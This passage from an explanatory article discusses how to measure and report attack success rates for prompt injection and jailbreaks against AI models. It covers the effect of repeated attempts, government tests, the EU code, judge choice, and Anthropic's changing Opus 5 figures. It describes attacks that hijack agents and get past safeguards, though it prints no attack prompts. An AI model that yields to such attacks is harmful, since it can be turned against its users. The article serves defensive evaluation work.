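The number of attempts can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. For older Claude models, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time, so readers could not have calculated the 100-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate.

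Percentages without counts can also look more precise than they are. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attacks had a 78.6% success rate by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's computer-use test for Opus 5 had 14 scenarios. If the Opus 4.6 test was the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the 78.6% rate runs from about 49% to 95%.

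### Government testers and the EU code

Among official sources, CAISI argues most directly for repeated attempts. When it tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It concludes that several attempts can give "meaningfully different, and possibly more realistic, estimates of risk" where attackers can retry. It does not recommend a specific number of attempts.

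A better attack made an even larger difference. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the same Claude model, which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used during development, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. An ASR@N can therefore be low because the attack was weak, even when N is large.

The two institutes also study attacks by people. With Gray Swan and several developers, CAISI analysed a public competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Such a competition is good for finding weaknesses, but the share of successful attempts is harder to interpret because participants learn as they go and concentrate on whatever seems to work.

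A European Union code of practice describes how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their legal duties. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories to the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, but they may use a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

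The code's more specific requirements concern elicitation, or getting a model to show what it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), tests must match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model, as well as its expected use. The institute lists rate limits and computation per answer among the things testers can adapt. This implies an N that a real attacker could reach, but the requirement, as the institute summarises it, sets no number.

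The institute also notes that some developers report pass@5 in tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, so it is the capability version of ASR@5. It can still miss a capability, because a model that solves a task 10% of the time would fail all five attempts 59% of the time.

### When success rates are comparable

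Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. They liken violating the first condition to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under an old one. Comparing ASR@1 with ASR@392 has the same problem, which a larger sample of patients or prompts would not fix.

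Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators make clear what an attack success rate measures by writing down a threat model with three parts: what counts as success, which harmful goals the test should represent, and what the attacker knows and can do. Evaluators must also state how they combine several attempts into one result. In their review of published work, the researchers found that definitions of attack success rate were often ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation.

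Valid measurement depends on the prompts as well as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "harmful" prompts about politics from an earlier study of attacks. Complying with only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy; seven were borderline and two were acceptable. If a model answered all ten, the attack's success rate in that category would be 100%, but this would be weak evidence about the model's safety.

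The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight ways of judging harm on the same outputs, and in one comparison, which model appeared more robust depended on the method and the cutoff. The experiment covered only two open models and two attacks. The paper also reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that researchers often took their criteria from earlier datasets or judges without stating them.

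Anthropic's results show how hard it is to keep a measure constant. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included new figures for Opus 5, less than six weeks after the first set.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, success with one attempt | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
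| Coding attacks, share of attempts that succeeded | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding attacks, scenarios broken in 200 attempts | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Malicious coding requests refused | 89.0% | 83.6% |

The Gray Swan benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804. The September prompt injection tests also included fallbacks for the first time, in which an earlier model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a safety classifier blocks a request to a newer one. Fallbacks may explain much of the increase in the coding test, because Opus 4.8 had done much worse in that test in July, when 7.03% of attacks against it succeeded. Sonnet 5's rate in the same test stayed at about 0.3%.

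Anthropic published the new figures for all the models it compared, so readers can still compare models within one document. On the September benchmark, the attack rate fell from 4.8% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% from July with Fable 5.1's 1.0% from September would wrongly suggest that the rate had only halved.

Tests by different companies can produce different rankings of the same models, as well as different estimates of the risk. In OpenAI's tests, the average success rate for hidden instructions was lowest for GPT-5.6 Luna at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. Anthropic's July figures for 15 attempts give the opposite order, with Sol at 20.0%, Terra at 30.4% and Luna at 43.9%. The companies used different attacks and numbers of attempts, and either difference could explain the reversal.

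### A minimal report

With the following information, a reader could tell which questions a test answers and whether its results are comparable with others.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Settings | Model version, system prompt, temperature, truncation, thinking, safeguards and fallbacks |
| Attempts | Success at several values of N, and whether the prompt changed between attempts |
| Judge | The definition of harm, and the rates of missed harm and false alarms for each model and attack |
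| Prompts | Where they came from, and how many harmful answers each one produced |
| Severity | Separate results for minor and serious harm |

When no answers were harmful, the report should also give an upper confidence bound, calculated in a way that allows for repeated prompts. Suppose a test draws 100 answers to each of 300 prompts and finds nothing harmful. If the answers are treated as independent, the rule of three puts the mean harm probability below 3/30,000, or 0.01%, with 95% confidence. Model B from the earlier example, whose mean is exactly 0.01%, would pass such a test only 5% of the time, as that confidence level implies. Model A has the same mean but would pass 15% of the time, because a sample of 300 prompts may include few or none of its weak ones. A more reliable bound requires more prompts as well as more answers.

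The cost for short answers is modest. If the 30,000 answers average 500 tokens, the model writes 15 million tokens, which would cost $150 at an assumed price of $10 per million. The judge then reads them all. If it flags 1% and a person spends two minutes on each flagged answer, the human review takes ten hours. Drawing 10,000 answers per prompt would multiply the cost and the review time by 100, which is why the estimation methods in the previous section are useful.

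Agents cost far more to test because each attempt may involve many steps. Anthropic's coding test required 8,000 runs for each model and setting. At an assumed 100,000 tokens per run and the same price, each combination would cost $8,000. A small laboratory might reasonably choose a lower N for agents, provided it reports the choice.

Evaluators who keep individual results can publish the number of harmful answers for each prompt with almost no extra work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that evaluators often cannot correct a flawed comparison afterwards because they did not record enough detail. Evaluators can publish the counts without the prompts to avoid giving attackers a list of those that most often produce harmful answers.

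Researchers disagree about how much of this is necessary. Luo and Gowda think a few samples per prompt are usually enough, although their evidence comes from very small models. Anthropic calls its test of 200 attempts deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know their target's setup and risk detection when they retry. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure, since one verified harmful answer proves a weakness exists, however often it occurs.

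Thinking Machines Lab treats unplanned variation between runs as a fault to fix, while Joshi and colleagues argue that making a model deterministic hides the behaviour that evaluators most need to see. Safety evaluators can address both concerns by removing computing noise while still drawing many random answers, and by recording the random seed (the number that determines the draws) so that others can reproduce each answer.
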